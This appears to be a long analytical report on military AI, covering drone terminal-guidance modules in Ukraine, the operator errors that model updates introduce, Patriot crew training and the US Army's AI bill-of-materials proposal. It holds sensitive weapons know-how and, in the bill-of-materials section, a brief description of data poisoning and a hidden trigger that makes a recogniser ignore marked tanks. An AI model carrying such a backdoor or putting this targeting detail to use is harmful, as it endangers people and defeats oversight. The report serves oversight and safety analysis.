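Kendall said the dogfighting programme's successes contributed to his decision to go ahead with collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed jets that fly alongside crewed fighters and have no safety pilot aboard. General Atomics first flew its version, the YFQ-42A, in August 2025. In *Semi-autonomous Collaborative Combat Aircraft flight conducted using mission autonomy software*, Taylor describes a later flight of more than four hours, on which Collins Aerospace software carried out mission-level commands sent by a person on the ground.

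In October 2026 the Air Force announced that an F-22 pilot had directed a YFQ-44A, the rival aircraft built by Anduril, from the air. ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test* reports that the pilot gave broad tactical instructions and the onboard software worked out the manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. From that description, the software could be either hand-written rules or a neural network, so the flight does not show how predictable learned controllers are. In either case, a broad order leaves more choices to the software than a precise one, and the pilot has to anticipate those choices while flying the F-22.

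Little has been published about these aircraft carrying weapons. *Semi-autonomous combat aircraft tested in U.S. Air Force distributed operations exercise* (Military Embedded Systems, 2026) describes a July 2026 exercise in which ground crews loaded inert missiles and the aircraft took part in simulated scenarios. In September, *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters* (Trevithick, 2026) reported that full teaming trials were still to come. The Air Force had already awarded production contracts to both companies in June, before those trials could show how well fighter pilots anticipate what their uncrewed partners will do. It plans to have 500 combat-ready aircraft by 2032.

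The Air Force also wants to move software freely between the two types through a common government-owned architecture. A report reposted on the blog Instapundit names Collins and Shield AI as suppliers of the software. Shield AI was one of the four developers whose controllers flew the X-62A in 2022. The report quotes the officer in charge of fighter procurement saying that the best algorithms could go quickly onto any compatible aircraft, whoever supplied them. A pilot who has learned how one YFQ-44A behaves may then encounter another that looks identical but flies differently because it runs different software.

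## Software updates to AI-guided drones

Ukrainian crews already fly drones that look identical but run different software. Many are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which an operator steers into the target using video from an onboard camera. Russian jamming often cuts the radio link during the final approach, so Ukrainian companies sell small computer modules that complete the approach without the operator. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) dates large-scale use of AI guidance to 2025 for FPV drones and 2026 for longer-range fixed-wing drones.

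### From lock-on to impact

CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* draws on interviews with officials, soldiers and manufacturers to describe two of these modules. With TFL-1, made by the company The Fourth Law, the pilot finds a vehicle in an enlarged part of the video and flips a switch. A red square appears around the vehicle and the module takes over the flying. One algorithm tracks the vehicle, another operates the flight controls, and a neural network keeps refining the vehicle's outline. Velhan's *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost* cites Le Monde's report that TFL-1 guides the drone over the last 400 to 500 metres.

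VGI-9, another widely used module, works in much the same way. If the radio link holds after lock-on, the pilot can still nudge the drone towards, say, a tank's thinner armour. If the link fails, the drone continues alone and will probably hit the tank, but not necessarily at a point the pilot chose.

The operator may have to decide quickly. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes an intercepted video in which the screen repeatedly shows signal loss, then a message that the drone is awaiting target confirmation. The drone locks on about six seconds later.

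In both modules, a person chooses the target and the model only has to track it. The model might lose a truck behind trees, or switch its lock to a similar truck alongside. Other modules do more than track a chosen target. A Ukrainian kit called ZIR detects and labels possible targets, including infantry, tanks and civilian cars, from 1 kilometre away.

### Reported hit rates

Operators told CSIS that FPV missions typically succeed 10 to 15 per cent of the time, though highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50 per cent. CSIS reports that autonomous guidance raises success from about 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, which it calls a three- to fourfold improvement. That multiple is correct only if the starting rate is near 20 per cent. Compared with a highly skilled pilot, the success rate would be 1.4 to 2.7 times as high.

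CSIS is independent of the manufacturers, but it gathered these figures in interviews and not in a controlled trial. The other published figures come mostly from people with something to sell:

- The Fourth Law's chief executive, quoted by Litnarovych, claims that TFL-1 makes strikes two to four times as effective.
- DroneXL's *Ukraine’s AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025) gives preliminary data from one brigade, whose hit rate with the company's modules rose from 20 to 80 per cent.
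- UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming* reports ten hits in ten early test launches of TFL-1. That result is compatible with a true hit rate as low as 74 per cent.
- The Bumblebee, a drone from a company founded by Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, has a claimed direct-hit rate of over 70 per cent. DroneXL (2026) traces this to a sales pamphlet that a New York Times reporter obtained.

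Soldiers disagree about how well the technology works. A brigade commander whose pilots had used TFL-1 since March 2025 called it "a system that really works" in dev.ua's coverage of the manufacturer's fundraising. But a drone operator named Bohdan, whose unit had tested AI targeting, told Euromaidan Press that it was "raw, unfinished tech" and struggled with vehicles moving over uneven ground. Both could be right if they used different products or different versions of the same product.

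A higher hit rate is good evidence that the guidance helps against jamming, but it does not show when the drone loses its lock on the target or what it then hits.

### Who updates the software and how crews find out

Manufacturers do most of the retraining. CSIS reports that Ukrainian engineers frequently retrain their target-recognition models because the Russians keep changing their decoys and camouflage. The engineers favour small models, which run on cheap chips and need less new data. Training images come from the companies' own battlefield operations, social media and the defence ministry, whose Avengers team lets approved companies train models on parts of its labelled collection. The team keeps a separate set of images for testing, which shows tanks in different colours, hidden in bushes or covered by anti-drone nets.

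The clearest account of an update's timing concerns Zvook, a network of microphones that recognises aircraft and missiles by their sound. When a new type of drone appears, Zvook's developers need about a week to collect enough recordings of it. They then upgrade every station remotely.

Public accounts give much less detail about how often drone crews receive new versions or how they learn what has changed. ZIR's maker collects feedback from new pilots and supplies written and video instructions, which could describe the changes. Crews who aren't told about a change might find that the target lock behaves differently on drones that look identical.

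UAS Vision repeats a claim that new operators can learn to use TFL-1 in about ten seconds. That may be enough to learn which switch to flip, but a crew needs many flights to learn when the lock fails. If the video cuts out before impact, the crew may not find out why a drone missed.

### How a better version can make a team worse

Suppose recognition software on a reconnaissance drone labels vehicles, and an operator accepts or corrects each label. Version 1 is right in 90 of 100 scenes. The operator has used it for months and corrects all ten errors, so the operator and software together get all 100 right. The manufacturer then installs version 2, which is right in 93 of 100.

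| | Version 2 right | Version 2 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 right | 86 | 4 |
| Version 1 wrong | 7 | 3 |

Version 2 of the software fixes seven of the ten old errors but makes four new ones in scenes that the earlier version always got right. The operator still corrects the three old errors that remain, but has no reason to doubt the software in those four scenes, so the team's score falls from 100 to 96.

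Whether the update does harm depends on how many of the old version's errors the operator had learned to catch. If the operator catches a share *k* of the old errors and none of the new ones, the team gets 90 + 10*k* right with version 1 and 93 + 3*k* with version 2. These are equal when *k* is 3/7, or about 43 per cent. The update therefore hurts crews who caught more than that share of the old errors and helps those who caught less. An acceptance trial with newly trained operators would show an improvement but would not reveal the harm to experienced ones.

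The fall could be larger. The team scores 96 if the operator looks afresh at the seven scenes that version 2 has fixed. An operator used to reversing the software's answers in those scenes would turn seven right answers into wrong ones, and the team would score 89.

The crew can recover by learning the new errors. If each of the four appears about once in 100 scenes, they will need an average of about 208 scenes to see all four. If version 3 arrives after 100 scenes, they may never catch up with the changes.

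### Experiments on updates in human-AI teams

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) tested whether such losses occur with real people. Paid online workers played a game in which an AI called Marvin judged whether boxes on an assembly line were defective. A worker who accepted Marvin's answer earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 if it was wrong. The worker could instead have the box checked perfectly, for no reward. Marvin was right 80 per cent of the time at first, so accepting every answer earned nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0). Workers could make money only by learning to recognise the boxes on which Marvin failed, such as blue squares.

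After 75 of the 150 rounds, Marvin's accuracy was raised to 85 per cent. For one group of workers, the kind of box that caused errors stayed the same. For a second group it narrowed, for instance from all blue squares to small blue squares, so there were no new errors, and the workers' results improved. For the remaining group, Marvin began to fail on boxes it had previously judged correctly. Until these workers learned the new pattern, they did worse than they would have with the old, less accurate Marvin.

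Workers in the game could easily learn when Marvin made errors, because the errors followed a simple, visible rule and workers saw after every round whether they had been right. Drone crews often lack both advantages, so they might take longer to adjust to an update, although a warning about the new errors would help them.

Bansal and colleagues also measured how often ordinary retraining introduces new errors. For each of three tasks, predicting reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans, they trained one model on 200 cases and a second on 5,000. The second model was always better at ranking cases by risk, but its compatibility score, the share of the first model's correct answers that it also got right, was only 40 to 76 per cent. In the drone example the score is 86/90, or 96 per cent. A model trained on only 200 cases is weak, so a mature recogniser retrained with a few thousand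 extra images would probably keep more of its correct answers than these models did.

### Training a new version to keep old successes

Ordinary training gives a new model no reason to preserve what the old one got right. Bansal and colleagues added one by changing the penalty that the training algorithm tries to reduce:

total penalty = *L* + *λD*.

Here *L* is the usual penalty for an error. *D* equals *L* for cases that the old version got right, and zero for the rest. If engineers set *λ* to 1, the penalty for an error doubles when the old version got that case right. Raising *λ* prevented more of these new errors, with little loss of accuracy at first but more as *λ* grew.

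Engineers can also train the new model to copy the old model's probabilities, but this passes on the old model's mistakes unless they restrict the copying to cases it got right. Later researchers call errors that the old model did not make "negative flips". *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes a method by Xie and colleagues that starts with a limit on the rate of negative flips and approximates that limit through this kind of copying. Another approach combines the answers of several models. *RAGFlip* (2026) cites a proposal by Schumann and colleagues to set the parameters to values between those of the old and new versions.

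*Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) tailored the update to individual users and achieved a better balance between accuracy and compatibility, though the benefit varied greatly from user to user. An army could hardly give each drone crew its own model, but it could more easily let an experienced crew keep the old version until they have tried the new one.

Changing supplier is harder because the new developer may have no access to the old model. Bansal's method needs only the old model's answers on the training cases, though, so a ministry with a shared image collection could run the old model on it and give the new developer the results. *RAGFlip* examines a similar situation in document-search software, where a system that someone else trained independently replaces the old one.

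No known shortcut identifies the new errors reliably. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked inside language models for signs that an update had made a particular answer worse, and found that how well each sign worked depended mainly on the task. Testers therefore need to run both versions on the same images and compare the answers one by one, because the overall scores of 90 and 93 per cent do not reveal the four new errors.

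### Fixed versions, scheduled updates and learning in use

Leaving a drone's software unchanged lets its crew build up knowledge of how it behaves, but the software's tests become outdated. The Avengers team trained its first models on footage from roadside cameras, and those models became much less useful when Russian forces left northern Ukraine and stopped driving freely along the roads. Unchanged software also gives the enemy more time to find its weaknesses.

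Scheduled updates give testers time to compare versions and let crews know when to expect a change. A commander could forbid updates during an operation and keep the old version available in case the new one performs worse. The schedule needs an exception for emergencies, such as a new decoy that fools every drone on the front, but crews will have the least time to learn about emergency updates.

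Testers cannot approve a fixed version of a system that keeps learning during use. Two drones that were identical in the morning could behave differently by evening, and an enemy could deliberately show them misleading examples. One-way drones have little chance to learn like this because they destroy themselves. TFL-1 adjusts the target's outline from frame to frame throughout the approach, but this does not require changing the network's parameters.

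### When a change calls for tests, a legal review or retraining

Every change to a model's parameters justifies some new tests, and the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons also requires retesting after changes. Some of these tests can be quick, because a computer can run the updated model on thousands of stored images without a drone flight. Testers can then reserve flight tests for changes that affect steering, timing or the warhead.

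A state needs to repeat its weapons review, the legal examination before use, when an update changes what the weapon does or undermines a fact the reviewer relied on. Crews need retraining when an update changes the errors they have to watch for or how a control works, even if it does not require a new review.

| Change | New tests | New weapons review | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model on a faster chip | Check that answers and timing match | No | No, if they match |
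| Model retrained on new camouflage | Compare versions image by image | If errors exceed what the review assumed | If there are new errors for crews to catch |
| Lock now continues after the pilot releases the switch | Simulator and flight tests | If it removes a way to stop the attack | Yes |
| Software begins to choose targets | Full programme | Yes | Yes |

A software update could allow a familiar drone to choose its own targets. The Fourth Law's published plan lists automatic targeting after guided crashes and guided bombing. In July 2026, DroneXL (2026) reported that the company's module had moved from retrofit kits to a drone in Ukraine's official catalogue. At the company's first level of autonomy, a person picks every target. A drone that chose its own targets would need a new review even if it used the same airframe, camera and chip.

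### The case for speed and the US reforms

Slow updates can also lead to deaths. Skydio, a US drone company, told CSIS that it had designed its X2 to US military requirements from the early 2010s, when jamming was a minor concern. The drone used fixed radio frequencies, and Russian jamming defeated it in Ukraine in 2022. Old software can endanger civilians too, and CSIS says regular retraining reduces misidentification when the enemy changes tactics.

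The US Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, wants much faster updates. In its AI strategy of 9 January, it orders its chief AI office to get vendors' latest models into use within 30 days of public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying models (Department of War, 2026). Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) contrasts this with the 18 months Microsoft took to make GPT-4 available on its Top Secret cloud.

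The 30-day target applies to general-purpose commercial models, not to target recognisers. But in the same memo, Secretary Pete Hegseth calls for the department to update AI capabilities in operators' hands "faster than the enemy can adapt". He writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", lists testing and certification among possible "blockers", and creates a monthly board that can waive requirements not set by statute.

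On 28 September 2026 Hegseth signed a memo to speed up the use of weapons and sensors against drones. According to the department's release, reprinted by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, the services will not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use "unless a material change creates a new risk". Legal reviews should generally take no more than 10 days once the reviewers have the information they need. ExecutiveGov reports that commanders must also weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, and that officials must use test results another service has already accepted.

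The rule is sensible for unchanged equipment because repeating an identical review wastes time. For learned models, much depends on who decides whether a change is "material", a term the release does not define. A supplier could argue that the risk has fallen because version 2 gets 93 scenes right instead of 90. An official who had seen the four new errors might disagree, particularly if the model had labelled a friendly helicopter as a hostile drone in one of them. Requiring the image-by-image comparison with every update would give the official that evidence without adding much delay.

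Two days after signing the memo, Hegseth created Project Agincourt to prepare a new command for autonomous warfare. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the project's leaders aim to start the command's operations by 1 October 2027. In an October letter quoted by MeriTalk, they wrote that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would decide which systems to expand and which to cut.

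Combat can expose a product that works only in demonstrations, but frequent updates make the results hard to interpret. If an early version hits 240 targets in 300 attempts and its replacement hits 60 in 100, the combined hit rate is 75 per cent, even though the current version's rate is only 60 per cent. Analysts could separate the two versions' results only if someone recorded which version flew each mission. Even then, they would need about 290 strikes with each version to have a good chance of detecting an improvement from 70 to 80 per cent. A force that updates its drones every week may replace a version before it has flown that many strikes.

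Rare errors, such as a target lock that jumps to a civilian car, would take even longer to measure. The National Law Review describes a Senate proposal for a similar command with its own authority over operational tests. Such a command could test each update quickly and close to the crews who will use it, but it would also be under pressure to field the software it was judging.

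## How operators are trained and certified

Crews can allow for a weapon's errors only if somebody finds the errors and teaches crews to recognise them. Before the two Patriot shootdowns of 2003, the US Army had found some of the system's errors but had not taught its crews about them. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, commander of Fort Bliss, home of the Army's air defence school, asked the Army Research Laboratory to explain how this had happened. John Hawley and his colleagues spent that summer and autumn reading the inquiry reports, interviewing staff and watching crews train.

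### What Patriot crews practised

Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reports that Patriot crews trained for air battles much as they learned to set up their equipment, by repeating fixed routines. The Army also assessed them on those routines, so crews and commanders mistook skill at the routines for readiness to fight. Operational tests had repeatedly shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified the objects it tracked. The crews' training and written procedures did not include this information, and the Army let them go on believing that the system would not confuse aircraft with missiles.

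Developers had assumed that operators would make up for the misclassifications, but nobody tested whether they could. When tests revealed human errors, officials tended to call them training problems that schools and units could fix later, but the problems mostly went unfixed. Hawley adds that after the 1991 Gulf War the Army gave crews less training and staffed them with less experienced soldiers. In an unpublished 1992 paper, he summarised the known dangers of relying on automation in air defence.

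### Certified and qualified

*Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams* (Hawley and Mares, 2007) describes how one Patriot battalion certified its soldiers. They had to pass 12 groups of tasks, called tables, in order.

| Tables | Deadline after joining the unit | Test |
|---|---|---|
| I–IV: basic skills | 90 days | All tasks for the soldier's post; an easy simulated air battle |
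| V–VIII: working as a crew | 180 days | All tasks; a battle of medium intensity |
| IX–XII: advanced skills | 270 days | All tasks; a high-intensity battle |

Refresher training continued for the rest of a soldier's posting. Table VIII was the entry standard for Patriot crews, and people Hawley's team interviewed called it a "learners permit". A crew at that level could handle a battle in which everything was what it appeared to be. The Army's inquiry into the shootdowns concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

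Hawley and Mares distinguish a certified crew from a qualified one. They cite a rule of thumb that a novice needs at least 5,000 hours of practice, or two years of full-time work, to become an entry-level expert. At that pace, 180 days provide about 1,230 hours, a quarter of the total, though time at the Army's schools also counts. Israel required at least 31 months of training and unit experience before it fully certified a Patriot tactical control officer. US air traffic controllers on long-distance routes needed 28 to 40 months. Other organisations thought this much preparation necessary, but that does not prove that a crew with 31 months' preparation would have held its fire in 2003.

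The content of the training mattered as much as its length. Hawley and Mares wanted crews to master the routines first and then face confusing scenarios that contained surprises. Replaying the events of 2003 would not be enough, because the next surprise would be different. After a scenario has been used about three times, trainees recognise it and learn to beat the exercise. After each exercise, an expert should explain what the crew did wrong and why, and let them try again.

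### What the Army changed

After 2003 the Army taught crews that the system could be wrong and how to question its classifications. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011), also by Hawley, describes a new control called Weapon Safe, which stops the system from firing at a track until an operator consents. Crews had been putting launchers on standby to get a second look, and Weapon Safe gave them one.

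Training methods changed less. From autumn 2005 to summer 2006, one unit prepared to test new Patriot software meant to correct many of the faults exposed in Iraq. The soldiers completed the planned training events but missed the performance goals, and in the test, attacks on friendly aircraft were still too frequent. Army evaluators concluded that operators needed more training to use the new software than the Army's standard provided. By 2011, the Pentagon's director of operational testing had reached the same conclusion about Patriot.

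Hawley's team also ran a demonstration course in which expert instructors gave soldiers repeated practice with immediate feedback. The results were positive, and units could afterwards obtain the extra training equipment. But the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which the team considered more important. Soldiers also kept moving to new posts before they became proficient. *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* describes a desktop course in firing decisions that other researchers later developed for less experienced crews. In 2017 Hawley found that training was still not much longer, and that when a test departed from its script, crews made mistakes like those of 2003.

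Much of this evidence comes from Hawley, a researcher who was also campaigning for reform, although official test findings support him. He had grown less confident that training could solve the problem, and by 2017 he was no longer sure what "adequately trained" meant for someone supervising a nearly autonomous weapon, because people are so bad at staying alert for rare failures and stepping in when one occurs.

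### Learning when a model is wrong

Instructors have to find a learned model's errors by testing, since nobody can read them from its parameters. A model with frozen parameters normally gives the same answer to the same image, so instructors can save the images on which it failed and let crews practise on them. Patriot's trainers could not do this with the false missile tracks because they could not reproduce them. The simulator must run the same version of the model as the weapon, and it should use real sensor images where possible, because artificial ones may cause different errors.

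Through practice, a crew forms a mental model of errors, an idea of when the software will be right or wrong. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied what makes such a model easy to form in *Beyond Accuracy: The Role of Mental Models in Human-AI Team Performance*. They used the assembly-line game described earlier, in which workers decided when to accept answers from an AI called Marvin.

The researchers varied the complexity of Marvin's errors, so that Marvin failed on one kind of object for some workers, such as red squares, and on two kinds for others, such as red squares and small circles. Workers with the simpler pattern earned more. Earnings also generally fell as objects gained more visible features, because workers had more possible explanations to consider. People learned a pattern better if Marvin failed on every object that fit the pattern and on no others.

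Marvin failed on every small circle, but one worker first concluded that it failed only on small red circles, and then lost money on small blue ones. The worker took roughly 45 rounds to start reliably rejecting Marvin's answer for all small circles.

The experiment probably overstates people's ability to learn. The researchers hired 25 workers for each condition and removed the lowest-scoring quarter. They did this to exclude careless workers, but it may also have excluded some who tried and failed. Few other studies can resolve this, since *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little research has compared different patterns of AI error.

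Inconsistent errors are hard to learn because a crew can see several cases without seeing an error. If a recogniser always mislabels lorries under camouflage nets, a crew will notice after a few lorries. But if it mislabels one in five, a crew that has seen five has a 33 per cent chance (0.8⁵) of having seen no error. The crew may then conclude from experience that the recogniser can be trusted with lorries under nets.

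### Teaching people the model's failures

Instructors can save crews this trial and error by telling them where a model fails. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) examines an earlier attempt by Mozannar and colleagues, in which software searched for groups of cases on which a model did badly, described each group in words, and turned the descriptions into advice for users. The advice made people more accurate when they classified photographs with help from an image-recognition model, but not when they answered exam questions with help from a language model.

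To find out why, Stringham and colleagues defined two measures of whether a failure pattern is worth teaching:

coverage = errors in the group / all the model's errors

error ratio = errors in the group / right answers in the group.

The snow-blind recogniser described earlier made all 50 of its errors on 60 snow images. "Snow" therefore has a coverage of 100 per cent and an error ratio of 50 wrong answers to 10 right ones, or 5, so it is well worth teaching. For the recogniser with scattered errors, snow covers only 3 of the 50 errors and has an error ratio of about 0.05. Teaching its crew to distrust it in snow would make them reject 57 right answers to avoid 3 wrong ones.

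As models improve, instructors may have fewer error patterns to teach. Stringham and colleagues sorted 4,900 school mathematics problems by the skill each required and looked for skills on which a model got at least one problem in three wrong (an error ratio of at least 0.5). GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older language model, had five such weaknesses, which accounted for 37.6 per cent of its errors. The stronger GPT-4o had one, which accounted for 11.2 per cent. A user who had learned that one weakness would be unprepared for the other 89 per cent of GPT-4o's errors, unless sorting the problems differently revealed more patterns.

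Finding the patterns automatically was also difficult. In some tests, another language model came close to identifying the known weaknesses when given all the wrong answers and asked what they had in common, but Mozannar's method did not come close. Poor descriptions of the failures could therefore explain why the earlier teaching had not helped users of the language model.

The choice of final test could also explain it. In a user study by Stringham and colleagues, teaching helped people anticipate when the model would fail but showed no benefit in how many questions the person and model together got right. This may be because a person can correctly distrust an answer without being able to supply a better one.

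*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) shows how large that second problem can be. The researchers gave people questions on which an AI had low confidence. When the AI was wrong, 61 per cent of those who saw its two leading answers still adopted its suggestion. Those who rejected it did little better, getting 28.9 per cent right compared with 22 per cent. Likewise, a crew that knows its recogniser fails in snow still has to identify vehicles in snow by eye. Crews therefore still need training in ordinary vehicle recognition, as well as permission to leave a vehicle unidentified and hold fire.

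A certification test should include both right and wrong answers from the model, because a candidate who rejected everything would pass a test containing only errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people received advice from an AI that was right 75 per cent of the time. Changing how they saw the advice affected how often they followed it, but not how well they told good advice from bad. A training course could likewise make operators more suspicious in general without making them better at judging the model's answers.

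### Australian commanders and AI recommendations

Requirements for people who approve attacks recommended by an AI can be much vaguer than those in Patriot's tables. Australia's Defence AI Policy of March 2026 calls for lawfulness, adherence to values-based principles and proportionate controls. According to a 2026 article on The Cove, neither the policy nor published Australian doctrine defines the standard a commander must meet when using such a recommendation.

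The article describes a commander who has 90 seconds to decide whether to attack a target that an ally's model recommended with a stated confidence of 0.94. The legal officer has 30 seconds to advise. No standard procedure covers the decision, so the commander invents one, which includes asking the legal officer whose rules apply.

The article proposes a course module on authority over AI-derived targets, for new officers and for those at staff college. It does not specify the module's length, examination or renewal. It also suggests procedures that units could try before their next exercise. In one, the operator reads out the recommendation, its confidence score, the model's identifier and any warning about the data's origin, and the commander acknowledges each item. In another, staff flag a recommendation if the model has recently changed. The attack can still go ahead, but the flag changes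 what staff must record and when they must review the attack afterwards.

Reading out the model's identifier would tell everyone which version they were using, but it would help the commander decide only if the commander had learned how that version differed from the last one. Neither procedure provides for teaching those differences. The article also warns that people can follow every step correctly while deferring to the machine's judgement. A course that tested officers only on the wording of the procedure would repeat the mistake of Patriot's drills.

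### A certificate for one software version

A force could instead allow operators to use only the version of a recogniser on which they trained. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) suggests a useful starting point, which is for developers to tell users how a model performs on particular groups of cases. An operator's certificate for an invented drone might contain the following.

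| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Software | Version 2 of the recogniser, on both drone and simulator |
| Tested conditions | Farmland and desert, visibility over 5 km |
| Errors taught | Four new kinds, including lorries under camouflage nets |
| Recognition test | 30 images of each kind of error, mixed with 120 that the model gets right |
| Controls test | Stop an attack; state what the drone does if the radio link fails |
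| Expiry | After six months, or when an update brings new errors to learn |

Testing candidates on 30 images of each type of error allows a reasonable pass mark. If they may miss up to two, a pass gives 95 per cent confidence that they catch at least four in five errors of that type. An operator who catches 95 per cent would pass about four times in five. With only 14 images and no misses allowed, a pass would give the same confidence, but that operator would fail about half the time.

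The 240 images take an hour at 15 seconds each. With an hour of teaching beforehand, each operator would spend two hours on each update. A force of 10,000 operators would spend 20,000 hours, or about ten people's working time for a year. Monthly updates would take each operator 24 hours a year, which seems manageable, but weekly updates would take 104 hours, or more than two working weeks.

Preparing the test may take more work than taking it. If each kind of error turns up once in 100 scenes, testers need about 3,000 labelled scenes to collect 30 examples of each, and more for practice. They must finish this before crews can use the update, so a tactic that defeats the old version would keep working in the meantime. In an emergency, a commander could let crews use the update after only reading a warning, with a second person checking each target. For routine updates, the force could extend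 existing certificates if an image-by-image comparison with the old version found no new errors worth teaching.

### Operators as handlers

In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) extends his earlier comparison with dog handlers. He argues that a list of dos and don'ts may be enough for a low-risk tool but not for an opaque system in war. He thinks the people who direct such a system should be its handlers, with enough technical knowledge and familiarity with the system to judge when they may lawfully and ethically let it act on its own. An army could apply this by giving operators more authority as they gained experience with one system.

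Wood also explains that hours of practice are a poor basis for a handler's authority unless they include the conditions in which the handler will use the weapon. A drone may reliably hit enemy vehicles but take no account of civilians nearby. A handler who has watched it hit a hundred vehicles on an empty range knows a good deal about its aim but nothing about how it behaves in a town.

In one of Wood's examples, two Labradors both fetch an object on command, but the one trained for hunting races straight to it, while the one trained to guide a blind person puts that person's safety first. Two identical drones can likewise behave differently if they run different software, so an operator's authority should depend on experience with the software as well as the aircraft.

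The proposal can work for expendable drones, even though each one destroys itself on its first attack, because experience with one drone applies to the next if both have the same hardware and frozen model. Crews can also pool what they learn, whereas a dog handler's knowledge of one dog may not apply to another. For this to work, units have to record misses and wrong targets, including those that happen after the video cuts out.

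Frequent updates are a more serious difficulty. Under the 5,000-hour rule, an operator takes about two years to become an entry-level expert. If the drone is updated monthly, the operator would use about 24 versions in that time and never become an expert in any of them. But much of what the operator learns, such as the terrain, the enemy's habits and the camera's limits, remains useful after an update. A force could grant a lasting qualification for these skills and require a short test for each version, much as airline pilots hold a licence and a separate rating for a type of aircraft. Experienced operators should take the version test too, because they have the most habits to unlearn.

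Wood expects the handler's role to make responsibility easier to trace. Holding handlers responsible is fair only if they know which system they have been given, so a force that adopted the proposal would have to forbid updates that handlers aren't told about.

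## The US Army's attempt to make AI suppliers document their models

A military can tell its operators what an update changed only if the supplier discloses it. In 2023 the US Army proposed that suppliers list what went into each model they sold. The proposal came from Project Linchpin, which builds shared standards and infrastructure for training, testing and fielding machine-learning models, including those made by outside companies.

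### From bill of materials to baseball card

Software buyers often ask for a software bill of materials, a list of a program's components, so they can check whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. AFCEA's *U.S. Army Is Considering AI Bill of Materials* reports that Young Bang, a senior Army acquisition official, discussed an AI version with companies in Philadelphia on 25 May 2023. Breaking Defense's *The Army wants to use AI BOMs to ‘catch up’ to China* (2023) reports that in August he called the AI version "critical" and asked industry for feedback.

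The US Army published *Automated Artificial Intelligence Bill of Materials for AI/ML Ops* (2023), a formal request for comments, on 30 October. Replies were voluntary, limited to seven pages and due by 1 December. According to DefenseScoop's *Army issues new RFIs for Project Linchpin artificial intelligence initiative*, a supplier completing the bill of materials would list the software components behind the model, describe its design, settings, training data and intended use, and trace the origins of the data.

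The Army's main concern was security. Bang feared that an attacker might poison the data, altering it so that the model learns a mistake, or plant a hidden trigger. A recogniser with a trigger might ignore any tank with a particular mark on its turret. Bharat Patel, who led Linchpin, also worried about models built on free public ones. Demarest (2024), in *Army may swap AI bill of materials for simpler baseball cards*, quotes him asking how the original model was trained and "who touched that model".

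Companies feared for their intellectual property. *US Army seeks industry input on AI bill of materials* (Demarest, 2023) reports that Bang had tried to reassure them by saying the Army would not reverse-engineer their products. On 22 April 2024 he told reporters that the Army was now working on an "AI summary card", which he compared to a baseball card, with some statistics about the algorithm and its intended use. Breaking Defense wrote that the Army had abandoned the bill of materials "amid industry outcry", while Demarest wrote that the Army was revising it and that more meetings would follow. There is no public sign that the Army later made either document compulsory.

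The security company Trail of Bits thought the original proposal covered too little. In *Our response to the US Army's RFI on developing AIBOM tools* (2024), it recommended also listing how people had labelled the data and how the data had been processed. It added that no such list would show whether an attacker had controlled the order in which the model received its training examples. But it conceded that practical tools for tracing data automatically were still years away.

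The proposal would have helped operators less than security staff. Published descriptions of it include training data but not test results for each condition. A crew might have learned that the training images lacked a type of vehicle, but not how often the model mislabelled it.

### What the documents contain

Developers outside the military already record much of this information in standard documents, such as datasheets for datasets and model cards for finished models. Courtney reports in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (2026) that the Pentagon's manual for testing AI systems uses similar documents, called data cards and model cards. Test reports and version logs cover most of the remaining information.

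| Document | Typical contents | What a user can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Places, dates, sensors, labelling method, number of images of each type | Whether the model learned from vehicles and ground like those in the area |
| Model card | Intended use, results by condition, known failures | Whether the planned mission suits the model |
| Test report | Testers, test images, thresholds, every kind of error | How far to trust the figures on the card |
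| Version log | Date of each change, reason, new errors | Whether this is the model the crew trained on |

The datasheet also helps testers. According to Courtney, the manual requires the government's test data to be independent of the contractor's training data, and testers can confirm this only if they know what data the contractor used. If the government and the contractor both took tank photographs from the same public collection, the model could score well on the test because it had been trained on some of the same pictures.

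### A card with a missing vehicle

In DefenseScoop's *Army rethinks its approach to AI-enabled risks via Project Linchpin* (2024), Patel warns that a model made for Europe will not work "out of the box" in the Indo-Pacific, because the trees and other surroundings differ. The vehicles may differ too. Suppose a supplier sells a model that finds lorry-mounted rocket launchers in drone video, and its model card includes these figures.

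| Vehicle | Training images | Vehicles in test | Labelled "launcher" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket launcher | 6,000 | 400 | 372 (93%) |
| Cargo lorry | 20,000 | 1,000 | 20 (2%) |
| Bus | 5,000 | 300 | 3 (1%) |

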